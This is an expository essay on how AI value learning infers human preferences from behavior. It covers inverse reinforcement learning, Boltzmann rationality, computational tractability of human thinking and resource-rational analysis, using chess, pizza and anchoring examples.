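# Computational limits on human thinking and the inference of human preferences from behavior

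## Why inferring preferences requires a model of how people think

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence such as their behavior, rather than from a list of goals that designers write in advance. What a person does depends on how they think as well as what they want, and for many everyday problems, finding the best answer takes far more calculation than a human brain can manage. A system with the wrong model of this thinking can collect years of data on someone and still draw the wrong conclusion about what they want. Some researchers in cognitive science and AI hold that the limits on human computation should determine which models of the mind such a system uses.

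Researchers study value learning because goals are hard to write down. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that outside artificial settings such as a Go board, designers have very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly, and that a highly capable machine with a wrong objective is dangerous. He proposes instead a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behavior as evidence, including their commands, requests and inaction. De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that most work on value learning infers values from behavior, even though people care about much more than their actions can show.

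### Working backwards from behavior

The main technical method for inferring preferences from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The numbers are obvious for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but not for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. IRL starts from records of people doing the task, searches for a reward function that would explain what they did, and uses that function to represent their preferences.

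Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published real-world use of IRL they know of. A team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to capture how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

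A system could also just copy what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list three cases where inferring the reward function is worth the extra trouble: when the system must outperform the people it learned from, when it must work in a new environment, and when someone needs to understand what it is doing. Economists estimate preferences for similar reasons. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust recount how economists estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then used them to predict what buyers would choose under other taxes. The economists calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gas would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut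 carbon dioxide emissions.

Both fields rely on the idea of revealed preference, that a person's choices show what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea from economics into IRL, recommender systems and the training of language models on human ratings. Theorems show that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, they can be represented by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One such axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

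But the theorems do not guarantee that any particular choice expresses a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Reward function, policy and planner

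Armstrong and Mindermann separate what a person wants from how the person thinks. The reward function, R, represents the wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner, p, represents the thinking, including skill, short-sightedness, forgetfulness and bias. It turns the reward function into a policy, π, which is a full description of what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only behavior, at best the whole policy, and has to infer both R and p from it, which means solving one equation for two unknowns.

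Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction. A forward model predicts behavior from a person's beliefs and goals, and an inverse model runs from behavior back to beliefs and goals. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, note that the forward model can serve as an ingredient of the inverse one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the dependence explicit:

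P(R | π) ∝ P(π | R) · P(R)

Here P(R) is how probable the observer thought the reward function was before seeing anything. P(π | R), the likelihood, is how probable the behavior would be for a person with that reward function. But a reward function produces no behavior until some planner acts on it, so the likelihood has to be a sum over the planners the person might have:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

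For each planner, the observer calculates how probable the behavior is for someone who wants R and thinks that way, then weights the result by P(p), the probability that the person thinks that way. The formula assumes that how people think does not depend on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without P(p), so the observer has to supply P(p). They prove that even complete knowledge of the policy, combined with a preference for simple explanations, cannot replace it.

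### Perfect rationality and Boltzmann rationality

Most methods avoid the sum by assuming a single planner. The simplest choice is a perfectly rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) defines a person as rational if their planner always returns a policy with the highest possible expected reward. A person whose planner falls short for at least one reward function is irrational, which includes anyone who has blundered at chess while trying to win.

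Since real people plainly do blunder, IRL assumes only that they are approximately optimal, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, put it. The usual way to spell out "approximately" is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

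P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0 (chance), 73% at β = 1, and more than 99% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the person's choices approach perfect rationality.

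Economists call the same formula multinomial logit and explain it differently. In the derivation that Rawat and Rust give, people always choose what they most prefer, but their choices look random because an observer can't see everything they care about. So we can't tell from a good fit to the formula whether someone makes random mistakes or has private reasons.

The assumption is still standard in 2026. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and all comparisons. This amounts to treating human error as uniform noise, which does not describe systematic errors or the choices people make while learning what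 they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film viewer who tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Boltzmann rationality with a constant β does not model this early exploration.

Boltzmann rationality is also an odd model of a person with limited computation. The Q-values in its formula come from looking all the way ahead, so a Boltzmann-rational person does this hard calculation without error and makes mistakes only in the easier step of choosing among the options.

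### One chess move, two conclusions

In Russell's chess example, a player loses because they made a mistake at some point, a move that led to a forced loss. A machine that saw the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational "might well conclude that the human preferred to lose." Russell writes that to avoid such conclusions, the machine must take into account how people actually think.

Suppose a chess player makes a move, B, that wins a pawn within two moves but gives up a forced win five moves deep. Before the move, an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the player wants to lose, perhaps to please a child.

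Now suppose the observer assumes that the player searches deeply. Such a player sees the forced win, so someone who wants to win would play B with a chance of only 0.05, and someone who wants to lose would play it with a chance of 0.95. Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%.

The observer now thinks that the player is probably trying to lose. Suppose instead that the observer assumes a search of two moves. At that depth B is simply a free pawn, so a player who wants to win takes it with a chance of 0.9, and a player who wants to lose plays it with a chance of 0.1:

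(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.010 / 0.820 ≈ 1%.

The move and the prior are the same in both calculations. An observer who is unsure how deeply the player searches has to use the full sum over planners, and the answer then depends on the weights:

| Weight on deep search | Chance of B if the player wants to win | Chance of B if the player wants to lose | Resulting chance of "wants to lose" |
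|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 90% | 0.135 | 0.865 | 42% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.525 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.815 | 0.185 | 2% |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1% |

Without weights, the value in the last column can't be calculated, so it is "undefined". With even weights, the move provides almost no evidence about the player's goal, but it raises the chance that the player is using two-move search from 50% to about 85%.

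Allowing for random error does not correct the inference of an observer who assumes deep search. The chances of 0.05 and 0.95 already allow for it, since the Boltzmann formula gives them for two moves whose values differ by 1 when β is about 2.9. A lower β would weaken the conclusion, but at β = 0 the move is equally likely under either goal, so the observer learns nothing and still puts the chance that the player wants to lose at 10%. More data makes the inference worse. With β at 2.9, a second blunder of the same kind makes the observer 98% sure that the player wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that repeated suboptimal actions distort inference under Boltzmann rationality.

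In serious chess, researchers can assume that players want to win, so they can use the moves to infer limits on the players' thinking. Outside games, an observer is seldom as sure of the goal. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares the moves of professionals in high-stakes tournaments with those of an engine far stronger than any human. Because the players have strong incentives to win, the study attributes their departures from the engine's choice to limited thinking. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) also treats winning as the reward function that all players share, and uses their moves to infer how much computation each one does. This amount can vary because players may plan longer against strong opponents, for example, and have less time per move in fast formats such as blitz.

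### The argument from computational limits

An observer who has to make assumptions about planners could take them from a catalog of known biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a catalog is limited by the current state of psychology and may leave out something important. Ho and Griffiths add that findings about particular biases carry over poorly to new situations, because it is hard to know which mental shortcut will dominate there. The theory of perfect rationality can be applied to any situation, but people are not perfectly rational.

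Modeling human thinking in terms of its computational limits seems to offer both generality and realism. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, imagines a superintelligent system trying to work out what the people around it want. The system should not infer that people have no interest in a cure for cancer just because they haven't discovered one. It needs to be able to simulate what an agent with much tighter computational limits than its own would do. Griffiths compares this to a parent trying to find the motive behind a toddler's very strange series of actions.

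Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument in print. Many of the decisions people face are too hard to solve optimally, they write, so a system should expect people to make rational use of limited resources, and should build that expectation into the probabilities it gives to different ways of deciding. Laid out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Human thinking is tractable: people carry out only computations that finish with realistic amounts of time and memory.
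2. People use their limited means well enough that their goals and their limits together predict their choices.
3. Models with such limits narrow down which preferences fit a person's behavior.
4. Using these models makes the inferred preferences more accurate.
5. What the models recover is what an AI system should serve.

Not all supporters defend every premise, and some allow exceptions. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat while knowing it is bad for them, Griffiths replied that limited computation was not meant to explain all suboptimal behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that the approach "may" avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about narrowing down preferences. They are more confident about what a system should serve, and count it as an advantage that the approach ties preferences to how people would act if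 they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed".

One premise can also hold while another fails, as the chess player shows. Perhaps no human could search every line to the end of the game, but this player could have seen five moves ahead and was careless. If we assume the player plans only two moves ahead, "wants to win" is the better explanation of move B, but that explanation is wrong if the player saw the forced win and chose to spare the child. And an observer who correctly infers that a parent wants to win still has to decide whether to help, since the parent might, on reflection, prefer to let the child win.

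## What it means for human thinking to be tractable

The argument's first premise, that human thinking is tractable, comes from cognitive science. Van Rooij called it the Tractable Cognition thesis in *Tractable Cognition* (2003) and gave a 2008 article the same name. Under the thesis, a theory of what the mind computes is implausible if no realistic mechanism could carry out the computation. A theory can fail this test before anyone runs an experiment, and even if it fits what people do in small laboratory tasks.

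The vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any thinking system: what it computes (which output goes with which input), what procedure it uses, and what physical material it runs on. The thesis concerns the first question, because some rules linking inputs to outputs require so much computation that no procedure, on any material, could produce the outputs in time.

A planner is a theory of this kind, so we can ask whether a brain could run whichever planner a value-learning system assumes.

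### Thirty toppings, a billion pizzas

In *Cognition and Intractability*, van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues introduce the problem with a pizza order. A customer can have any combination of toppings and wants the one they value most. If the value of a combination can be unrelated to the values of its toppings, the customer can be sure of finding the best one only by considering them all. Each topping is either on or off, so 30 toppings allow 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. Considering them all at 100 per second would take about four months, or about three and a half centuries if there were 40 toppings.

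If a pizza's value is just the sum of its toppings' values, the problem is easy. The customer goes through the list once and picks every topping with a positive value, which requires 30 checks for 30 toppings. But this customer ends up with every topping they like on one pizza, including ones that taste bad together.

A more realistic version gives a value to each topping and a bonus or penalty to each pair. Suppose a customer values olives at 3, ham at 2 and pineapple at 2. Combining olives with ham subtracts 3, and so does combining olives with pineapple. Taking every topping with a positive value gives a pizza worth 7 − 6 = 1, while the best choice, ham and pineapple, is worth 4. With 30 toppings, 465 numbers (30 for the toppings and 435 for the pairs) describe a customer's tastes completely, compared with a billion in the unrestricted version. Yet nobody knows a method that finds the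 best pizza quickly for every menu.

"Quickly" here refers to how the work grows with the size of the problem, n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. At 100 steps per second, the difference looks like this:

| Items (n) | n steps | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
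| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 0.3 seconds | 9 seconds | 4.1 months |
| 40 | 0.4 seconds | 16 seconds | 3.5 centuries |
| 100 | 1 second | 1.7 minutes | 4 × 10¹⁸ centuries |

A brain that ran 100 times as fast, or did 100 steps at once, could handle only six or seven more toppings in the same four months.

The pizza problem with pairs is NP-hard. NP is a large class of problems for which a polynomial-time method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Computer scientists have looked for such a method since the 1970s, and most believe that none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, was still unproved when the pizza example appeared in 2019. All the hardness results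 below assume it.

### Polynomial time or a small parameter

To apply the thesis, we need a precise line between tractable and intractable. The usual choice is polynomial time, and van Rooij calls the resulting version the P-Cognition thesis. One reason for this choice is that we don't know what kind of computer the brain is, and the line should be in the same place for any realistic kind. Computer scientists widely accept that all realistic computing machines, including neural networks and machines that work in parallel, differ in speed by at most a polynomial factor. A problem that takes exponential time on one therefore takes exponential time on the others.

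Van Rooij thinks this line excludes too much. Suppose that every topping is worth 1, and that some pairs clash so badly that no pizza should contain both. The best pizza leaves off as few toppings as possible while avoiding every clash. Finding it is an NP-hard problem called Vertex Cover, but the customer can use the fact that only a few toppings have to go. They start with every topping and pick any pair that clashes. One of the two has to go, so they try removing each, and in both cases move on to another pair that still clashes. Each removal doubles the number of options, so if k removals are enough, the customer compares at most 2ᵏ pizzas, however long the menu is.

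With 100 toppings and k = 10, this takes about 100,000 steps, or ten seconds at 10,000 steps per second. With k = 20 it takes three hours. Going through all combinations of 100 toppings at that speed would take 4 × 10¹⁸ years.

A problem like this is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning it can be solved in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. The exponential part depends only on k. A small parameter doesn't always make a problem tractable, though. One example is finding the smallest group of party guests such that everyone else knows someone in the group. Researchers expect no comparable shortcut for this problem, even when the group is small. Checking every group of 10 among 100 guests, at 10,000 groups per second, would take about 55 years.

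Van Rooij's preferred version, the FPT-Cognition thesis, allows any theory whose problem is fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. She argues that a rule for rejecting theories should not reject true ones. The polynomial-time version would rule out the idea that people solve the clash problem, even if no real menu had more than a few clashes. But the relaxed version is harder to apply. Every problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, so the test depends on whether the parameters are small in practice, which only observation can establish.

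A dispute about vision shows how easy it is to misidentify what makes a problem hard. John Tsotsos proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether some set of pixels in an image matches a target well enough, and he concluded that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied that the problem is hard only if brightness values can be enormous. For an image of 1,000 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, Kube's method needs on the order of 256 million steps, while an exhaustive search would have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of pixels.

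Some psychologists think polynomial time is too generous a limit and regard anything beyond n² steps as excessive for a human mind. Van Rooij answers that even quite simple rules of thumb take n² steps, and that a method with an exponential part can be faster than that. For example, 2⁵ · n is less than n² once there are more than 32 items. *Tractability and the computational mind* offers her some empirical support, describing several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version holds up. It also describes a case from social reasoning in which the problems people find harder are not the computationally harder ones.

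### Rules of thumb

Many cognitive scientists respond to a hardness result by keeping their theory and adding that people follow it using heuristics, quick methods that don't always give the right answer. Suppose our customer keeps adding the topping that most raises the pizza's value and stops when no topping would raise it. They begin with olives, worth 3. Adding either ham or pineapple would lower the total by 1, so they stop and miss the better pizza.

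Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that the theory and the heuristic can't both be right. The customer orders ham and pineapple if they pick the best pizza but olives if they follow the rule of thumb, so any order that confirms one account refutes the other. A psychologist who believes in the rule of thumb should therefore drop the claim that people choose the best and say instead that they compute whatever the rule computes.

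An observer's assumption about how people choose affects the preferences they infer. If the observer sees the customer choose the olive pizza and assumes this was the best choice, they will wrongly conclude that the customer likes olives at least as much as ham and pineapple together. If they assume the customer used the rule of thumb, they will correctly conclude only that the customer likes olives at least as much as either ham or pineapple alone.

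Defenders of heuristics reply that the errors are few, but a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must err on infinitely many menus. If the list of errors were finite, someone could store the right answers in a table, check it first, and have a fast exact method. The menus that cause errors could still all be ones that nobody ever sees. The argument therefore refutes the claim that people choose the best pizza from every possible menu, but not the claim that they choose the best one from ordinary menus.

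The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that people have a toolbox of heuristics, each suited to different situations. That may well be true, but no fixed toolbox of fast heuristics can contain a correct one for every menu. If it did, the customer could run them all and keep the best pizza, and that would again be a fast exact method.

Gigerenzer also proposes that people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Van Rooij and colleagues welcome this as a change to the theory itself, but warn that it doesn't guarantee tractability. For example, a host might collect requests about a guest list, such as "invite Ann, or Bob, or leave out Carol". Finding out whether some guest list meets every request is NP-hard. Aiming to meet only a certain number of requests is no easier in general, because the host may set that number at all of them. Yet if each request mentions at most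 two people, a fast method can tell whether all of them can be met. Tractability therefore has to be proved for each problem, whether the goal is a perfect option or one that is good enough.

### Coming close to the best answer

Finding an answer close to the best one can be intractable too. This is a problem for the idea, popular among researchers who model thinking as Bayesian inference, that people always get close to the best answer even if they don't find it. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij consider the problem of finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations. A doctor who considers 30 diseases, each of which the patient may or may not have, faces the same billion combinations as the pizza customer. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find one whose probability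 is close to the highest, or one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold between 0 and 1, however low. Inferring someone's goals from their actions can be a problem of this kind.

"Close" also has several meanings. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish answers that are almost as good as the best, answers that look like the best, and answers that are probably the best. A diagnosis can be almost as probable as the most probable one yet share hardly any diseases with it. Problems also differ in how well they can be approximated. When the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a target, fast methods can get within any chosen margin. No fast method guarantees a useful approximation when the task is to find the largest group of people who all know each other.

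Kwisthout and van Rooij show what a convincing claim of approximation would involve. Suppose the doctor doesn't know some background facts, such as the patient's diet, and wants the diagnosis that is best in most of the possible cases. The doctor can guess the missing facts at random, work out the best diagnosis for that guess, repeat this several times and take a majority vote. If one of two diagnoses is best in 90% of cases, three guesses bring the chance of choosing the wrong one below 3%. If it is best in 51%, the doctor needs nearly 7,000 guesses to bring that chance below 5%. With many unknown facts, the majority can be far narrower than that, so in general the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts.

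Each guess also takes computation, and the amount depends on treewidth, which measures how far the causal links among the facts depart from a simple, local pattern. With 100 yes-or-no facts, working out one diagnosis takes about 3,200 steps at a treewidth of 5 and about 10¹⁴ at a treewidth of 40. The method is therefore tractable if the links are mostly local and the missing facts seldom change the diagnosis. Kwisthout and van Rooij cite some indirect evidence that human beliefs meet these conditions, but they know of no study that directly confirms that the missing facts seldom matter.

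Kwisthout and colleagues allow that minds approximate, but argue that approximation doesn't make a hard problem tractable unless the inputs are also restricted in some way. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, asks the more basic question of what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible answers.

### Behaving "as if"

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford explain many mental abilities as the best solutions to problems people face in their surroundings. They accept that these solutions are often intractable to compute, but think this doesn't matter. People can behave as if they had calculated the best action without calculating it, just as a bird flies without knowing any aerodynamics. On this view, the calculation is part of the scientist's explanation of the behavior.

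Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, agree that nobody needs to do probability theory in their head. But the hardness comes from the mapping from inputs to outputs, so it applies to any process that computes that mapping, including unconscious ones. We also know of no physical system that gets around it. Some researchers claimed that soap bubbles quickly find the shortest network linking a set of points, which is an NP-hard problem, but the claim did not hold up.

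Chater and Oaksford also suggest that evolution or long learning may have worked out in advance how people should respond. People could then store the right response to every situation. But someone who knows 100 toppings could face about 3 × 10²⁵ menus of 30, and people also cope with situations that neither they nor their ancestors ever met. If evolution instead supplied a good general procedure, it would still have to run in time. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, add that such appeals move the difficulty to evolution, which then has a hard problem to solve. They make the same objection to resource-rational analysis, which explains behavior as the best use of limited time, memory and attention.

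One reading of "as if" is still tenable. People may solve a problem correctly over the range of cases they normally meet, just as birds fly well in normal winds but fail in a violent storm. Within that range, people are indistinguishable from someone who could solve every case, but outside it the resemblance must break down.

I think this reading gives Chater and Oaksford much of what they want, and it matters for value learning.

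 A system that assumes an optimal planner may read people's preferences correctly from ordinary situations and misread what they do in unfamiliar ones.

### Small problems and typical cases

Van Rooij accepts the objection that tractability is no issue when the input is small, as it often is in real problems. Pizzerias, for example, usually list 20 or 30 finished pizzas, and anyone can read through 30 options. But the input has to be very small. Ten errands can be done in 3.6 million different orders, which would take ten hours to go through at 100 per second, and 20 errands can be done in more than 10¹⁸.

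A related objection is that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard even if its difficult inputs are rare. Van Rooij replies that the average case is often about as bad. Someone who looks for one particular combination of 30 toppings by checking the combinations in random order will check half of them on average, which still takes two months if checking them all takes four.

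This reply is weaker than the others because it assumes a blind search. A clever method can be fast on most inputs and very slow on a few. Van Rooij grants that the average case can differ from the worst case when some inputs are much more common than others. She points out that researchers seldom know how common each input is, and recommends leaving out the very rare ones and analyzing the worst case of the rest. This is sensible, but it means that an NP-hardness proof for the unrestricted problem shows little about everyday thinking until someone has described the everyday inputs.

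### Which planners the thesis excludes

Hardness results are common and apply to competing schools. Van Rooij (2018) lists theories of planning, language, vision, categorization and decision-making that researchers have reported to be intractable. Oaksford and Chater rejected logic as a model of everyday reasoning partly because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard, but the Bayesian inference they turned to is NP-hard too. Van Rooij concludes that a single hardness result is a reason to find the restricted version of the theory that people could carry out, rather than to abandon the whole framework.

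The thesis would be hard to refute by experiment. If people seem to solve an intractable problem easily, a supporter can always answer that the theory describes the problem wrongly or that the line for tractability is in the wrong place. But according to Van Rooij, if every tractable description of human thinking failed in the long run, that would suggest that thinking isn't computation. For now, the thesis serves as a constraint on theories, supported mainly by the fact that brains are finite and slow.

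For value learning, the constraint rules out any planner that is supposed to find the best action in every case of an NP-hard problem. It also rules out Boltzmann rationality wherever the exact values in its formula are intractable to compute. The observer, who has to supply the weights P(p), must assign these planners a weight of zero as literal accounts of how people think. The thesis doesn't determine how to divide the weight among the remaining planners, which can imply completely different preferences for the same person.

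If we don't know the tastes of the customer who ordered the olive pizza, what we can infer from the order depends on how they chose it. If they added up the values of the toppings, they dislike both ham and pineapple. If they followed the rule of thumb, they may like ham and pineapple together better than what they ordered. If they compared all eight possible pizzas, they like olives alone at least as much as any other combination. With three toppings on the menu, a human brain could manage any of these methods.

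## Resource-rational analysis and whether it makes thinking tractable

Resource-rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science, offers a way to choose among the many tractable planners. It assumes that people think in the way that best balances good results against the time and effort of thinking. This is the most developed version of the argument's second premise, that people's goals and limits together predict their choices.

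### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, argued in the 1950s that people can't always find the best course of action because they can't consider every consequence. He estimated that choosing the best move in chess would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations. Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. For example, a customer who will accept any pizza worth at least 3 to them reads down the menu and stops at olives, even if the next pizza, ham and pineapple, is worth 4 to them. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, reads Simon as saying that people think rationally until they run out of time or memory and then stop, with no guarantee that they spend their limited time in the best way.

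In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a different method, called rational analysis. Researchers work out which behavior would best serve a person's goals in their usual environment, then check whether people behave that way. Anderson wanted to avoid speculating about hidden mechanisms, so he advised assuming as little as possible about computational limits. Nobody can observe those limits directly, and each assumed limit gives a theorist another quantity to adjust. But the best behavior may be intractable to compute.

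In AI, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked which program is best for a given machine. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run would do better. By this standard, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out is worse than one that finds a decent move in time. A machine can always achieve bounded optimality, even when perfect rationality is out of reach, because the definition compares only programs that the machine can run.

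### The best method for a limited brain

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. For a single decision, the best mental procedure is

h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] )

H is the set of procedures the person's brain can run. For each procedure h, u(result) is the value of the decision, judgment or belief it produces, and E averages over the possible outcomes. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes (t), which mental resources it ties up (ρ), and how much those resources would be worth in other uses (λ). "Argmax" picks the procedure for which value minus cost is largest.

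Russell and Subramanian's definition needs no separate cost term, because the world changes while a program runs, so a slow program gets worse results. Lieder and Griffiths start from a similar definition that covers a whole lifetime, then add a cost term so that they can analyze one decision at a time. The term accounts for the time that a decision takes away from later ones.

Suppose a diner can choose a meal in three ways, and the net value of each is the value of the meal minus the effort of thinking. Exact search finds a meal worth 10 but takes 7 units of effort, for a net value of 3. A rule of thumb finds a meal worth 8 with 2 units of effort, for a net value of 6. A guess finds a meal worth 4 with no effort, for a net value of 4. A resource-rational diner therefore uses the rule of thumb and eats a worse meal than exact search would have found.

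The best method changes with the stakes. In the table below, the value of every meal rises or falls while the costs of thinking stay the same:

| Stakes | Exact search | Rule of thumb | Guess | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 2.5 − 7 = −4.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Guess |
| Normal | 10 − 7 = 3 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 | Rule of thumb |
| Four times normal | 40 − 7 = 33 | 32 − 2 = 30 | 16 − 0 = 16 | Exact search |

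Guessing is best when the stakes are below half the normal level, and exact search is best when they are above two and a half times the normal level.

This pattern makes the theory attractive for value learning. Without a theory, an observer would have to supply three planner weights, P(p), for the diner alone at every level of stakes. With the theory, an observer who knows the available methods and their relative costs only needs to learn how much the diner values their time. A few choices can narrow this value down, and the observer can then use it to predict when the diner will guess and when they will deliberate. This works only if the observer already knows what the diner wants, because a system that learns costs and preferences from the same choices can mistake one for the other.

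The formula can also produce Simon's satisficing, including the standard for what counts as "good enough". Suppose the pizzas on a long menu have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the effort of reading each description is equivalent to losing 0.2 on that scale. The customer should keep reading until the expected improvement from one more description falls to 0.2. If the best pizza so far is worth T, the expected improvement is (10 − T)²/20, which equals 0.2 when T is 8. So the customer does best to take the first pizza worth at least 8. If the effort of reading a description rises to 0.8, the threshold drops to 6.

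Lieder and Griffiths turn the formula into a research method with five steps:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use, with the cost of running them and the value of getting closer to the ideal solution.
3. Find the procedure in this class with the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
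5. Revise the assumptions from steps 1 and 2 where the predictions fail, then repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. People then estimated the percentage. Their estimates were higher when the wheel had produced a high number, although they knew the number was random.

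Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, derive this bias from the formula. For step 1, they define the problem as reporting a number as close as possible to the truth, given what the person knows. That knowledge gives each possible answer a probability. For step 2, they assume that the mind starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change. The mind is more likely to accept a change when the new value is more probable and when the current value is less probable. With enough repetitions, the anchor stops affecting the estimates, and they are right on average.

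Each adjustment takes time, however. Step 3 is to find the number of adjustments, n, that minimizes

expected cost of error after n adjustments + n × cost of one adjustment

The best n turns out to be very small, so the estimate stops short, on the anchor's side of the right answer.

A calculation that leaves out the randomness shows why. Suppose someone estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. They start from the sea-level value of 100°C, and what they know about altitude points to 70°C. Each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The penalty is 1 point for each degree of error and 2 points for each adjustment. The first adjustment removes 6 degrees of error and the fifth removes about 2.5, so both are worth making. A sixth would remove just under 2 degrees, which is less than the penalty for making it, so the person stops after five and answers 80°C. If the penalty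 for adjusting were halved, or the penalty for error doubled, the person would make nine adjustments and answer 74°C.

A first version of the derivation, by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), showed that people can make reasonably accurate decisions long before the anchor's influence has disappeared. The 2017 model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring, including a puzzle about incentives. Paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they come up with the anchor themselves, but usually not when the experimenter provides it. Researchers had concluded that two different mechanisms were involved, but the model explains both results with one. In two further experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when time was more costly and more when errors were more costly, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or were given it.

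Anchoring also affects salary negotiations. An employee may request a low salary because they started from the employer's opening figure and adjusted too little. An observer who assumed perfect rationality might wrongly infer that the employee cares little about money.

The derivation depends heavily on step 2. Like many models of this kind, it assumes that the mind represents uncertainty as probabilities and approximates the ideal answer by random sampling. The psychologist Isaac Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, objects that this covers too few of the ways a mind could work. Simple rules that aren't approximations of the ideal calculation sometimes do better with the same resources. People may also represent a problem differently from one task to the next, and the best procedure depends on the representation. A value-learning system based on the theory would still need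 someone to draw up the list of procedures.

### Finding the best method is a hard problem too

By definition, a brain can run every procedure in H, so a person who already has the best one never needs more computation than they can manage. Resource-rational analysis does not by itself make thinking tractable, though, because something must first find that procedure.

The diner only has to compare three known numbers, but a real brain can run far more procedures. There are about 600 trillion simple rules that check 5 out of 30 yes-or-no facts and then pick one of two actions. If people had to search through all these procedures before each decision, the theory would make their task harder than plain optimization. Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues raised this objection, writing that optimization "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added."

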